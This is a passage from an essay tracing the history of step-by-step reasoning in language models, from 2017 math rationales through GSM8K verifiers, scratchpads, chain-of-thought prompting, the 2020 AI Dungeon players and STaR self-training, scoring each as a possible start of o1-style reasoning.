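Ordinary language did get more attention over the next three years, mostly from people who wanted models to explain their decisions. One of them was Phil Blunsom, who co-wrote both Ling's paper and *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018). *e-SNLI* collected human explanations for a textual entailment dataset of 570,000 labelled sentence pairs. It describes Ling's set-up as specific to math problems and hard to transfer to language in general.

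The team tried both orders. A model that chose a label and then explained it was right 83.96% of the time, about the same as a model that gave no explanations (84.01%). When one network wrote an explanation and a second chose the label from the explanation alone, accuracy fell to 81.71% at best. The weakness was in the first network's explanations. About 64% were correct in a hand-checked sample of 100, and the second network was right 96.83% of the time when it read human explanations instead.

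In *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), Rajani, McCann and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned GPT, OpenAI's first pre-trained language model, to write a short explanation for a multiple-choice question before an answer was chosen. They then gave the question and the explanation to BERT, a Google model suited to classification. On the development set, accuracy rose from 63.8% for BERT alone to 72.6%. On the test set it was 64.7%, ten points above the previous best.

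Rajani and colleagues contrast their result with e-SNLI, but the two experiments differ in several ways. GPT was pre-trained on a large amount of text before it was trained to write explanations, and BERT still had the question as input if the explanation was poor. The comparison is also between two pre-trained models and one, so some of the gain may come from facts that GPT had learned and BERT hadn't, rather than from working in steps.

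The evidence remained inconclusive with better language models. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) used Google's pre-trained T5 on the same kinds of questions. A single T5 that produced the answer and explanation together did better than a pair of T5s that explained first and then answered, although the pair had twice as many parameters.

These mixed results are weaker evidence against the idea than they seem, because the datasets contain few problems that need many steps in sequence. Deciding whether a man who leans over a truck is touching it, for example, takes perhaps one inference.

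### Did the idea lie idle?

DeepMind returned to mathematics with *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019). Saxton, Grefenstette and colleagues generated two million training questions for each of many types of school mathematics. They knew of Ling's dataset and its rationales, but trained their models only on questions and final answers. They expected models with direct access to arithmetic, like Ling's, to do well, but left them out because they wanted to test general-purpose models.

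The best of these, a transformer with 30 million parameters, averaged 76% on new questions of the kinds it had trained on. It scored at least 90% on questions that used only addition and subtraction, and on questions that used only multiplication and division, but about 50% on questions that mixed all four operations with brackets. Saxton and colleagues suspected that the models had learned shallow tricks instead of working out the intermediate values that mixed expressions require. On 40 questions from British exams for 16-year-olds, the transformer got 14 right, equivalent to a grade E.

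They gave their recurrent models up to 16 extra steps without output before the answer. This improved the results, and a fixed number of steps worked better than Graves's adaptive computation time. They don't report trying to have the models write down the intermediate values, which is surprising given their diagnosis and the paper they cited.

So the idea did go unused to some extent. By 2019 Rajani's team had fine-tuned a pre-trained model on human explanations, and AQuA offered 100,000 worked solutions, but none of the papers discussed here reports fine-tuning a pre-trained model on those solutions. An attempt might well have failed. The networks of 2017 that wrote solutions as plain text scored at chance, and the e-SNLI model lost accuracy because its explanations were so often wrong. Steps are useful only if a model gets most of them right, and models that could do this for mathematics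 may not have existed yet.

### What later work took from it

The 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting cites Ling's paper as a forerunner and uses AQuA as one of its tests. This is better evidence of descent than anything connecting Graves to o1. Still, a citation shows only that researchers knew about a paper by the time they finished their own, not that it gave them the idea.

Zhou makes a stronger claim about OpenAI's 2021 work on GSM8K, which is that Cobbe's team followed Ling. GSM8K is about a twelfth the size of Ling's dataset, AQuA, though Zhou describes it as much larger. This error doesn't refute his claim about influence, but he was describing another company's project, and his slides are evidently a loose summary of it.

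The author lists suggest a different origin. None of the Ling paper's four authors helped write the 2022 prompting paper. But two of its nine authors, Zhou and Quoc Le, had co-written papers on program-writing networks in 2016, Le having worked on the system that queried a database in Lisp. At least those two were therefore thinking about intermediate steps before AQuA existed.

### How the 2017 paper scores

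| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | Partly | The model learns from human solutions how long to go on, but it mostly solved problems of one or two operations. |
| Written steps | Yes | It writes a rationale in words and formulas, and the answer comes last. |
| Trained behaviour | Yes | The habit is in the parameters, though only for multiple-choice math problems. |
| Outcome reward | No | Training keeps only the programs that reproduce a human rationale. |
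| Descent | Moderate | Later work cites the paper and reuses its data, but the evidence that it prompted that work is thin. |

The "partly" for learned computation is a judgement call. Any network that determines when its output ends will use more computation on some inputs than on others, and translation systems did this before 2017. A full pass would need evidence that Ling's model wrote more on harder problems and did better as a result, as Graves's networks did by computing for longer on harder parity problems.

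## Did it begin with scratchpads and answer checkers (2021)?

In the autumn of 2021, two teams trained large pre-trained language models to write out intermediate steps, and this time the steps made the answers much better. OpenAI published its results on school maths problems in October, and a Google team followed at the end of November with results on arithmetic and computer programs. The lag from either paper to o1-preview was about two years and ten months. OpenAI also trained a second model to judge solutions, using the correctness of the final answer as the training signal. It did not use that signal to train the model that wrote the solutions.

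### Teaching GPT-3 school maths

Cobbe and colleagues built GSM8K because they were unhappy with existing datasets. They complained that too many problems in AQuA, from 2017, followed a template, and that nobody had properly checked its written solutions. They hired people to write new problems and measured how similar the problems were so they could warn writers who were repeating themselves. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a final check on a sample, workers still disagreed about 1.7% of the answers. The solutions are in ordinary prose, which the team hoped would shed light on the "internal monologues" of language models.

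The simplest way to use the data was to fine-tune GPT-3 models of several sizes on about 7,500 of the problems and their written solutions. The team then had each model write one solution to each of the 1,000 problems set aside for testing. The models often made simple arithmetic mistakes, so the team also trained them to mark their calculations in a special notation, and a calculator filled in the results.

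A model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems, but only 5.2% when the team fine-tuned it to give just the final answer. This was a real change from 2017, when Ling's plain-text networks scored no better than chance. But a model that answers at once has no intermediate calculations to pass to the calculator, so the calculator may account for some of the gap between the two scores.

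Fine-tuning alone wasn't going to solve GSM8K, though. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, did much better than the smaller ones, but the team estimated from the trend that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many, to solve 80% of the problems.

### Writing a hundred solutions and choosing one

Cobbe's team thought that the models failed so often because they had no way to correct a mistake. A solution that went wrong early rarely recovered. The team's remedy was to have the model start again many times. Suppose a model solves a certain problem in only 2% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 is right is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. The difficulty is then to pick out the right one, and for this the team trained a verifier, a model that judges whether a proposed solution is correct:

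1. They fine-tuned a generator, the model that writes solutions, on the human solutions. They stopped after two passes through the data, because with longer training the generator's attempts became too similar to one another.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all. The team labelled a solution correct if it ended in the right answer and incorrect if it didn't.
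3. They trained the verifier on these labelled solutions. It reads a problem and a solution and estimates the probability that the solution is correct.
4. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 new solutions, and the system returned the one that the verifier scored highest.

During training, the labels came from comparing each solution's answer with the known answer. New problems come without a known answer, so the verifier has to use the text of a solution to predict whether it is correct.

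The verifier makes a prediction after every token, not only at the end. If x is the problem and s₁ … s_t are the first t tokens of the solution, its output V is an estimate:

V(x, s₁ … s_t) ≈ P(the final answer is correct | x, s₁ … s_t)

Verifiers that judged only complete solutions learned faster at first but soon began to overfit, improving on the training problems but not on new ones. The team suspected that judging the solution at every token encouraged the verifier to assess the reasoning instead of memorizing answers.

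In reinforcement learning, an estimate like V is called a value function because it predicts how much reward will follow from the current position. Value functions are a standard component of reinforcement learning systems, and OpenAI had trained one using only the correctness of final answers. It used V only to choose among finished solutions.

Like any outcome reward, the labels sometimes marked solutions with bad reasoning as correct. The verifier didn't always repeat this error. In one example from the paper, it gave a low score to a solution that reached the right answer through a faulty explanation. The team picked that example by hand, so it doesn't show how often the verifier scored such solutions low.

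### What the extra attempts were worth

The 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed the 175-billion-parameter model that wrote a single solution. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain from the verifier with making the model about 30 times larger. In a summary for general readers, OpenAI said its system solved 55% of a set of problems, nearly twice as many as a fine-tuned GPT-3 did. A small group of children aged 9 to 12 solved 60%.

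In one published example, a kennel has three German shepherds, which eat 5 kilograms of food a day each, and two bulldogs, which eat 3 kilograms each. The problem is to find how much food they need in a week. The large fine-tuned model multiplied 5 and 3 by seven days and added the results to get 56, without accounting for the number of dogs of each breed. The small verifier selected a solution that first calculated 15 kilograms a day for the shepherds and 6 for the bulldogs, then reached the right answer, 147.

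The small model had fewer parameters, but the method used more computation. Writing 100 solutions with a 6-billion-parameter generator and checking them with a verifier of the same size takes about seven times as much arithmetic as writing one solution of the same length with the 175-billion-parameter model (100 × 6 + 100 × 6 = 1,200, compared with 175). The method therefore replaced model size with test-time compute, and the paper has a section with almost that title.

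Accuracy rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a longer search is more likely to turn up a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. Taking a vote among the highest-scoring solutions helped, and with 100 solutions, limiting the vote to the top three to five worked best.

There are other signs that the verifier's judgement was fairly shallow. It didn't help when the training set was small. A large generator with a small verifier also did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the team suspected that the verifier relied on coarse rules of thumb.

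Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI describe as concurrent work a September 2021 paper by Shen and others, who trained a single model both to write solutions to maths problems and to rank them. Those solutions were mathematical expressions, not prose. If the essential step was to generate many solutions and rank them, the start probably dates to September.

### The earlier attempt to run programs with a network

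Scratchpads came out of a different line of research, on getting neural networks to work out what a computer program does. In *Learning to Execute*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2014) trained a recurrent network to read a short Python program one character at a time and then write what it would print. One program starts with 8,584, adds 920 eight times, then adds 1,500 and 7,567. The network had to produce the result, 25,011, without writing out any intermediate steps. Because it read each program only once, the researchers used only programs that could be run in a single pass, and excluded loops inside other loops.

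The researchers reported 99% accuracy at adding two nine-digit numbers, but this figure overstates the network's ability. When the network predicted the fifth digit of a sum, for example, the software had already given it the correct first four. They say accuracy would almost certainly be lower without this help.

In a separate test, the network had to repeat a string of digits from memory, and it did better after reading the string twice. Zaremba and Sutskever suggest that the second reading gave it a chance to fix errors and omissions before answering. So extra computation before the answer was already useful in 2014, although the researchers, not the network, decided when to use it. Dehghani and colleagues later tested their looped transformer on the same collection of program tasks.

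### How a scratchpad works

In *Show Your Work* (2021), Nye and colleagues left the transformer architecture unchanged and fine-tuned pre-trained models on examples that included the intermediate computation before the answer. They placed this computation between two markers and called it a scratchpad.

To add 29 and 57, the model first copies the problem and records a carry of 0. It adds the last digits, 9 + 7 = 16, and starts a new line with the digits still to be added (2 and 5), the 6 from that sum, and a carry of 1. On the next line, it adds 2 + 5 + 1 to get 8, so the result so far is 86 and the carry is 0. The model then closes the scratchpad and writes 86 as its answer. Each line contains everything needed for the next, so the model has to do only one small addition at a time.

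The team trained the models on numbers with up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers with nine and ten. Models that answered directly failed completely on these longer sums, but large enough models with a scratchpad did much better. This suggests they had learned something about the procedure and hadn't only memorized sums.

Training with a scratchpad also gives a model more information, because the examples include every intermediate result. To test whether this explained the improvement, the team took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. These did no better than models trained without one, so the benefit seems to come from writing the steps while answering. The models used no calculator, which makes this cleaner evidence for the value of written steps than the GSM8K comparison.

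In principle, a transformer could add numbers without writing out steps, because a circuit of fixed depth can work out all the carries in parallel. The models didn't learn to do this for longer numbers, and the scratchpad gave them a procedure that was easier to learn.

Anil and colleagues (2022) later found, in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, that models with ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on problems longer than those they were trained on, regardless of model size. Showing a pre-trained model examples of scratchpads in its prompt worked much better.

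### Tracing programs line by line

Nye and colleagues found that scratchpads also helped models evaluate polynomials. In their most ambitious experiments, they returned to the 2014 problem of running programs. The model had to run a Python program and write down the value of every variable after each line.

The scratchpad paper, from a few weeks before 2022, already included prompting a model to write its steps, in addition to fine-tuning. The team showed a model three complete traces followed by a new program, and the model could often continue in the same way without any change to its parameters. One program in a prompt takes the number 6, sets a counter to 2, and doubles the number each time it lowers the counter by 1, until the counter reaches 0. Its trace records the counter falling to 1 and the number rising to 12, then the counter falling to 0 and the number rising to 24.

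The team ran a harder test on MBPP, a collection of basic Python programming tasks. A model got credit for a task only if it gave the right output for all three inputs.

| Training data | Answers directly | Writes a trace first |
|---|---|---|
| The original MBPP programs | 10.3% | 5.1% |
| The same, plus programs written by a model | 5.1% | 17.3% |
| The same, plus two large outside collections of code | not reported | 26.6% |

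The scratchpad made the model worse when the model had only the original programs to learn from. It helped once the team added about 17,000 more programs. They had a 137-billion-parameter model write 80 programs for each of 374 training tasks, ran them all, and discarded any that crashed. The extra data lowered the score of the model that answered directly but more than tripled the score of the model that wrote traces. The best version reproduced about 42% of the traces exactly.

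This comes close to training a model on its own reasoning, but the model wrote only the programs, and the Python interpreter produced the steps by running them. The programs didn't have to solve the task they were written for, because the trace of a wrong program is still a correct record of what that program does. Training didn't use a reward for right answers to select which steps the model learned.

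Training on traces also lowered the share of tasks for which the model could write a working program, from 62% for the original model to 54% for the best tracing model. The scratchpads were short, since the models could write at most 512 tokens, while today's reasoning models can use tens of thousands.

### Where the two papers got their ideas

In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues cite Graves, the universal transformer and PonderNet, and describe a scratchpad as a simple way to give a transformer adaptive computation time without changing its architecture. They add that it also lets researchers teach the model how to use the extra computation. The 2016 idea therefore reached the researchers who worked on written steps, who kept its purpose but left out its halting unit.

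The scratchpad paper cites neither Ling's paper nor Cobbe's. Cobbe's team discusses Ling's data but cites neither Graves nor *Learning to Execute*. As far as the citations show, Cobbe's team arrived at written steps through maths problems and the scratchpad team through running programs. If so, it is hard to trace a single line of descent from one founding paper.

It is debatable whether scratchpads and chains of thought are different ideas, but the difference seems to be one of format and doesn't justify separate start dates. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, separates them on the grounds that a scratchpad stores intermediate results for later steps to reuse, while a chain of thought mentions them in sequence without managing them. This describes the addition example well, since every line restates the whole state of the calculation. But a transformer can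 also look back at any earlier token in a chain of thought, so later steps can reuse results there too.

Zhou labels both papers as supervised fine-tuning on human solutions. The label fits OpenAI's generator but leaves out the verifier. It fits the scratchpads only loosely, since an algorithm or an interpreter can produce the steps without a human annotator.

### What the models of 2021 still lacked

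Both teams started with models that had already learned a lot from ordinary text, and had them write their steps as ordinary tokens. Researchers could now fine-tune a model on text that included the steps, without the program search that Ling's 2017 system relied on. This made the method much easier to apply to new tasks.

OpenAI's other addition was to train a verifier on model-written solutions, each labeled by whether it ended in the right answer. In 2016, researchers had rewarded a network for writing database queries that returned the right answers, but OpenAI applied the approach to solutions in everyday language. OpenAI didn't use this signal to train the generator, so the system could only choose among solutions the generator could already write. The verifier could reject a solution with a mistake in it, but the generator would be just as likely to make the same mistake next time.

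Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and verifier separate to prevent the generator from overfitting, though they thought it should be possible to combine them. Later researchers built verifiers that grade each step of a solution, and used reinforcement learning to improve the generator itself.

Nye and colleagues were more explicit about the next step, suggesting reinforcement learning to teach a model to use its scratchpad without example traces. The model would earn a reward for a correct answer, and the reward would shrink as it used more scratchpad tokens, much like the penalty for computation in Graves's networks. Apart from the penalty on length, this is close to the definition of a trained reasoning model. The proposal takes up only a few sentences, though, and the team didn't test it. November 2021 has a good claim as a start event if a published suggestion is enough, but not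 if someone has to show that the idea works.

### How the two papers score

| Test | Verifiers (October) | Scratchpads (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | Partly. The model learns how long a solution should be, but the researchers fix the number of attempts. | Yes. Longer sums and programs get longer scratchpads, a pattern the model learns from examples. |
| Written steps | Yes. The solution is in prose and comes before the answer. | Yes. The steps are sums or the values of variables, written as text before the answer. |
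| Trained behaviour | Yes, for school maths. | Yes, for each task that the model trains on. |
| Outcome reward | Partly. Correct answers train the verifier but not the solution writer. | No. The team only proposes it. |
| Descent | Strong. Several of its authors helped lead the work on o1. | Moderate. One of Nye's co-authors was a core contributor to o1. |

The scratchpad paper does better on learned computation and has the more convincing experiment on whether written steps help. But the GSM8K paper, by Cobbe and colleagues, has the stronger claim to be the start, mainly because several of its authors later worked on o1. Three of the seven reasoning leaders in o1's credits, Kaiser, Mark Chen and Jerry Tworek, co-wrote it, and its two lead authors, Cobbe and Vineet Kosaraju, are listed among the foundational contributors. Another of the seven leaders, Wojciech Zaremba, co-wrote *Learning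 to Execute*. Nye's work is linked to o1 through David Dohan, who had written with him before.

Because the same people worked on both projects, the o1 team very likely knew about the earlier results. Kaiser's talk, which describes the slow progress on GSM8K, is further evidence of this. The overlap doesn't prove that o1 uses the same method, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about o1 to settle that, but no candidate from 2016 or 2017 has such direct evidence of a link to o1. The choice between the two 2021 papers barely changes the lag, since they appeared about a month apart.

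## Did it begin with chain-of-thought prompting (2022), or with the users who found it in 2020?

The most popular start date is January 2022, when nine Google researchers published the paper that gave chain of thought its name. The lag from that paper to deployment is a little over two and a half years, the shortest for any of the usual start dates. One problem with this date is that players of a text adventure game had already got GPT-3 to do arithmetic step by step in 2020. Another is that neither the players nor the Google team trained a model.

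### Eight worked examples

Users of GPT-3 already knew that the model did better at many tasks if they put a few solved examples before the question. Wei and colleagues added the working to the examples. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example would give only the answer, 11, but theirs first shows that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6. The new question is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. The model answered 27 after the ordinary example, but after the worked one it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

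The team wrote eight examples of this kind and used the same eight for four of their five maths datasets. They describe the method as combining two older ideas, each with a drawback. Training on written solutions, as Ling and Cobbe had done, required a large and expensive set of them, and ordinary prompting worked badly on problems with several steps.

PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 17.9% of GSM8K with ordinary examples and 56.9% with worked ones. The previous best was 55%, set by OpenAI's verifier system. PaLM beat it with eight examples and one attempt at each problem, though it was also about three times the size of GPT-3. Google didn't describe PaLM publicly until April 2022, so although the method dates from January, this result was probably added to the paper in a revision.

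The AQuA results are less impressive. Worked examples raised PaLM's score from 25.2% to 35.8%, one or two test problems short of the 36.4% that Ling's small network had scored in 2017. The comparison is uneven, because Ling's network had a large training set and PaLM saw four examples. Giving PaLM a calculator, as Ling's network had, didn't raise its score. The best of the models, OpenAI's Codex, reached 45.3%. LaMDA, an older Google model with 137 billion parameters, fell from 25.5% to 20.6%, about what guessing would give. Judged by AQuA alone, the field had improved little in five years, except that models no longer needed a training set for the task.

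### Small models got worse

Chain-of-thought prompting helped only large models. On GSM8K, it lowered the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model from 4.0% to 2.4% but raised that of the 175-billion-parameter model from 15.6% to 46.9%. The small models wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues put the threshold at around 100 billion parameters, but their own figures suggest a less sharp cutoff, since the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled its score, from 9.6% to 29.9%.

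A simple model of why size matters comes from Gwern Branwen, in *NN Inner Monologue*, a retrospective page by a writer who has documented GPT-3's abilities since 2020. If a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake spoils the answer, then

P(correct answer) = pⁿ

On a problem with five steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 59% of problems, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time solves about 95%. A model that is right 50% of the time per step solves only 3%, so writing out the steps helps it very little. These figures assume that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them, which is roughly how models behaved in 2022.

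Wei's team read 45 of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM's mistakes and classified 20 as misunderstandings of the question, 18 as missing steps and 7 as other errors. For example, when asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, this model multiplied 4 by 6. The largest PaLM first converted the 4 feet to 48 inches and got the correct answer, 8.

### Three controls

The worked examples put equations into the text, made the model produce more tokens before its answer, and helped it retrieve relevant facts. Wei and colleagues tested each of these effects separately. They ran all the controls on LaMDA, because queries to GPT-3 and PaLM were limited and expensive. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. ASDiv is a set of simpler word problems. In the last-letters task, the model joins the final letters of the words in a name ("Amy Brown" gives "yn"). In the coin task, it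 determines whether a coin is heads up after several people each flip it or leave it alone.

| What the examples contain | GSM8K | ASDiv | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 40.1 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 45.9 | not tested | not tested |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 39.4 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 38.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 46.6 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

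Prompting with equations alone tested whether the benefit came from having an equation on the page. This worked nearly as well as steps in words on ASDiv but didn't help on GSM8K, where the team thinks the questions are too hard to translate into an equation in one go. In their example, Mike scores 4 points in 20 minutes of ping-pong and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also miscalculated, since the equation comes to 9, which happens to be the right answer. With steps in words, it first worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second period, then added 4. This test therefore rules out the equation as the whole explanation on hard problems, but not on easy ones.

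The dots tested whether the extra passes through the network were enough by themselves. They weren't, but the test was limited because the number of dots matched the number of characters in the equation. An equation is usually much shorter than a chain of thought, so the model didn't get the same amount of extra computation. LaMDA also had no training in using dots.

The most informative control puts the steps after the answer. The examples contain the same words as before, so the order shouldn't matter if they work by reminding the model of relevant knowledge. But when the answer comes first, the model can't use the steps to reach it. The benefit disappeared on the maths and symbolic tasks in the table, and accuracy went to zero on the last-letters task, so the model had evidently been using the steps it wrote to reach its answers.

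The wording of the steps mattered less than one might expect. Two other co-authors wrote their own versions of the eight solutions, and LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6% on GSM8K with these. Solutions by the crowd workers who wrote GSM8K also roughly doubled the score of answer-only prompting. On some tasks, though, the result depended on finding the right prompt. On coin flips, one co-author's examples gave 99.6% and another's gave 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors failed to write examples that worked, while a third wrote examples that let the model solve the task perfectly.

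### A phrase instead of examples

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dispensed with the examples. Their procedure has two stages:

1. They put the question to the model, followed by "Let's think step by step", and it continues from there.
2. They append a second phrase to everything written so far, such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model completes it.

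"Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners" tested the phrase "Let's think step by step" on a 2022 version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. Adding the phrase to the prompt raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. The phrase helped more than eight examples without working, which gave 33.8% and 15.6%, but less than eight worked examples, which gave 93.0% and 48.7%.

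Kojima and colleagues also compared sixteen phrases on MultiArith. The word "First," scored 77.3% and "Let's think" scored 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." scored 18.8% and a remark about a good restaurant nearby scored 17.5%, about the same as using no phrase. The phrase therefore has to encourage step-by-step reasoning. Worked examples also have to suit the task. When they took theirs from a commonsense quiz, the model solved only 27.0% of the MultiArith problems.

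The method brought no gain on two sets of commonsense questions. On arithmetic, the model sometimes reached the right answer but kept going and changed it to a wrong one, whereas Graves's 2016 networks had learned when to stop.

### What the players found in 2020

Gwern dates the discovery of chain-of-thought prompting to July 2020, two months after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. He credits early users of OpenAI's programming interface and of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose "Dragon" setting ran on GPT-3. They found that the model failed at most multiplication problems when asked directly, but could often solve them if the player set up a scene in which a character worked through the problem one step at a time.

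Gwern wrote this page in or after 2023, but there is an earlier record. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) cites two posts from 2020 by a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid, who used dialogues in AI Dungeon to make GPT-3 break maths problems into steps and check possible answers one by one. It also cites a 2020 post by Zachary Robertson, who used a dialogue to guide GPT-3 through a problem in stages. The citations establish the year, but not the month or who was first.

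The episode became widely known through an April 2026 article in The Atlantic, which Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* lists as "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning", by Reisner. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities*, a short retelling, keeps the date of July 2020 and attributes the discovery to AI Dungeon players on 4chan, an anonymous message board. It calls them "among the first" to see a chain of thought at work, a more cautious claim than The Atlantic's headline.

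Other retellings have the dates wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, dates the players' discovery to 2022 and Google's paper to January 2024. AI Prompt Packs' *How 4chan Gamers Discovered AI Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google* gives 2022 and 2023. Both still place the players first, because they also date Google's paper too late. A reader who takes the players' date from either site and Google's from the paper itself will conclude that Google came first.

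### From anecdote to measurement

Reynolds and McDonell passed on the players' trick and explained it as most researchers would today: a model that has to answer at once gets a single pass through the network and no "scratch space". They also warned that a model that gives its verdict too early will only rationalize it afterwards, which Wei's third control later confirmed. The players had led GPT-3 through each step by hand, but Reynolds and McDonell proposed a fixed phrase that worked without human guidance: "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps." To end the reasoning, they had the software insert "Thus, the correct answer is" at the point where the model assigned those words the highest probability. Kojima's two-stage procedure, fifteen months later, is a simpler version of this.

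They did not measure whether it worked. The figures in their paper are for translation from French, and for reasoning they give a few examples. GPT-3 gets the maths example wrong. Asked for f(f(3)) where f(x) = x · x, it correctly works out that f(3) is 9, then concludes twice that the answer is 27 instead of 81.

Kojima's team tested Reynolds and McDonell's phrase on MultiArith and got 72.2%, so a prompt published in February 2021 could already produce most of the gain from "Let's think step by step." But they used a 2022 model with additional training, and the original GPT-3 may well have done worse. They also say Reynolds and McDonell treated the phrase as an example specific to one task, which is a little ungenerous, because the 2021 paper calls it generic and also tries it on a verbal analogy question.

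The start date therefore depends on whether one counts discovery, explanation or measurement. Users discovered step-by-step prompting in 2020, and a paper explained it in February 2021. The scratchpad team measured a version of it for computer programs in November 2021, though it worked less well than fine-tuning. Wei and colleagues measured it across arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic tasks in January 2022. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a survey from December 2022, credits Wei and colleagues with proposing the method and mentions scratchpads as the earlier attempt.

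Measurement matters here because players who share a dialogue that worked seldom share the ones that didn't, and the 2021 example shows how easily a wrong answer with plausible steps can go unnoticed. But measuring whether an idea works is different from having it, and the players had the idea about eighteen months earlier.

### Did anyone keep it quiet?

Some people who worry about rapid progress in AI have since claimed that a small group around AI Dungeon knew of the technique for years, that it was deliberately kept from spreading, and that this slowed the field. They cite this as evidence that researchers can gain time by not publicizing what models can do.

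A sceptic replied that the idea probably didn't come from AI Dungeon. Asking for steps is the obvious thing to try on a maths problem, people in the laboratories had discussed it many times, and it caught on when models became good enough to benefit. On this view, any delay had almost no effect on the pace of progress.

The public record fits the sceptic's view better. Gwern says that GPT-3 enthusiasts discussed the discovery widely and that he featured it on his own page about the model. Reynolds and McDonell published a paper on it within eight months. The slow uptake can also be explained without secrecy, because the results on model size show that the trick needed a large model, and few researchers had access to one. Particular people may still have chosen to say little.

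It is harder to tell whether the players influenced Google. Gwern writes that academic groups "rediscovered" the technique, which suggests they found it independently. Wei and colleagues cite Reynolds and McDonell on how results vary with the choice of examples, but don't mention the step-by-step phrase.

### Can prompting be the start if it trains nothing?

The obvious objection to both dates is that a prompt does not change the model. Without the eight examples, PaLM goes back to answering immediately, and changing that default requires training. Gwern speculates that models answer immediately because people rarely show their working in the text they are trained on.

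Defenders of 2022 can reply that prompting revealed an ability worth training. Wei and colleagues concluded that ordinary prompting gives only a "lower bound" on what a model can do. Reinforcement learning can reinforce a good chain of thought only if the model sometimes writes one. GPT-3 solved about three times as many GSM8K problems with worked examples as without, so anyone collecting successful attempts would have had that many more to start from.

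The team also read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in the right answer on GSM8K, and the reasoning was correct in all but one or two. Checking only the final answer would therefore have been a fairly good filter for sound reasoning, at least on problems where a lucky guess is unlikely. They warn that it would be much worse on multiple-choice questions. They also suggest that synthetic data might avoid the cost of having people write solutions for fine-tuning, which points towards training models on their own chains.

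The reply is good, but it shows only that prompting gave people a reason to train reasoning models. The scratchpad team had suggested reinforcement learning for written steps two months before Wei's results, so the suggestion didn't depend on them. If revealing the ability is enough, the start date is 2020, when the players revealed it. Someone who prefers 2022 has to argue that the start date depends on convincing other researchers, which took benchmarks and controls.

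It is also unclear how much of the ability the models had before fine-tuning. OpenAI had fine-tuned the GPT-3 models in both 2022 papers to follow instructions, using data that it hasn't fully described and that may have included worked solutions. Kojima and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the explanation, because the original GPT-3 and PaLM also improved.

### How the two candidates score

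| Test | Users (2020) | Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Learned computation | No. In the early dialogues, a person led the model from step to step. | Partly. The model writes more steps for longer problems, but only if the prompt asks for steps. |
| Written steps | Yes. | Yes. |
| Trained behaviour | No. | No. The habit disappears with the prompt. |
| Outcome reward | No. | No. |
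| Descent | Weak. A 2021 paper built on the users' posts, but nothing shows that the idea reached OpenAI's reasoning team this way. | Strong. Later work took over the method and the name, and Jason Wei went on to work on o1 at OpenAI. |

The main reason for saying "partly" is the last-letters task. PaLM's examples had only two-word names. It failed on four-word names without written steps, but with them it got 63% right, which took more steps than any example showed.

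## When were models first trained on their own reasoning, and when was that released?

In March 2022, researchers at Stanford and Google described a language model that wrote its own chains of thought and then trained on the ones that ended in the right answer. The usual list of start dates leaves this out, though none of the earlier candidates had trained a model on its own reasoning in ordinary language. OpenAI's 2021 work on verifiers came closest, but it used correct answers to train the model that judged solutions, not the one that wrote them. If outcome rewards are what made o1 new, the March 2022 paper has a better claim to be the start than chain-of-thought prompting, which appeared two months earlier.

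### The STaR loop

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, wanted a model to learn to write good steps without thousands of human solutions to copy. Their method, the Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a large set of questions with known answers but only a few worked examples. For commonsense questions, the team borrowed ten from the chain-of-thought prompting paper, after fixing a wrong answer and rewording some of the explanations. Each round goes as follows:

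1. With the worked examples in its prompt, the model writes a rationale and an answer for every training question.
2. The software keeps each rationale whose answer matches the known one.
3. For each question the model got wrong, the software adds the right answer to the prompt as a hint, and the model tries again. If the new rationale ends in the right answer, the software keeps it but removes the hint, as though the model had needed no help.
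4. The team fine-tunes the original model on the rationales from both attempts.
5. The fine-tuned model writes the rationales for the next round, and the loop continues until accuracy stops improving.

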